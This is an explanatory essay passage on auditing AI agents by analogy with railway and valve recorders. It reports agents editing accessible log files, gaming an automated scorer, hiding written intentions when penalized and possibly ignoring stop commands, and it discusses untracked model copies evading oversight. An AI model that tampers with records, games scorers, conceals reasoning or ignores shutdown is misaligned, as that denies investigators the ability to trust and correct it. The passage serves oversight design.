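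The lesson from railways about where to connect a recorder also applies to AI agents. Some of OpenAI's agents edited log files they could access, but the edits did not change the transcripts that the investigators used, because a separate mechanism had stored those transcripts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists a similar lesson, that security controls should be robust and independent of one another.

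The clearest difference between a valve and an AI model is that the model can be copied. An inspector can stand beside a closed valve, but a claim that a model has stopped covers every copy, including those the company doesn't know about. Readings from known machines can't rule out a copy running on a machine nobody knows about. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. This would make the model more like a machine in one place, but only if nobody has already taken a copy.

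The second difference is that the controlled system may tamper with its own record. Engineers can measure how often cables break because the breaks are accidental. An agent with access to two logs can falsify both, however rarely either fails by accident. The rate of falsification in one incident also doesn't reliably predict the rate in the next. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and agents trying to hide from human investigators might behave differently. A recorder's past reliability therefore doesn't remove the need to deny the agent access to it.

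Software also gives auditors evidence that machinery doesn't. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so their transcripts can suggest why they did something, which a valve's log can't. That evidence is open to doubt, because research that Ezell and colleagues cite found that penalizing a model for the bad intentions it writes down can teach it to hide them. Investigators can also rerun the model in the same situation, if the company lets them. Many models choose partly at random, so a rerun will rarely repeat the original actions exactly. A hundred reruns could show how often the model ignores a stop command, but an auditor would still need the original records to know whether it did so the first time.
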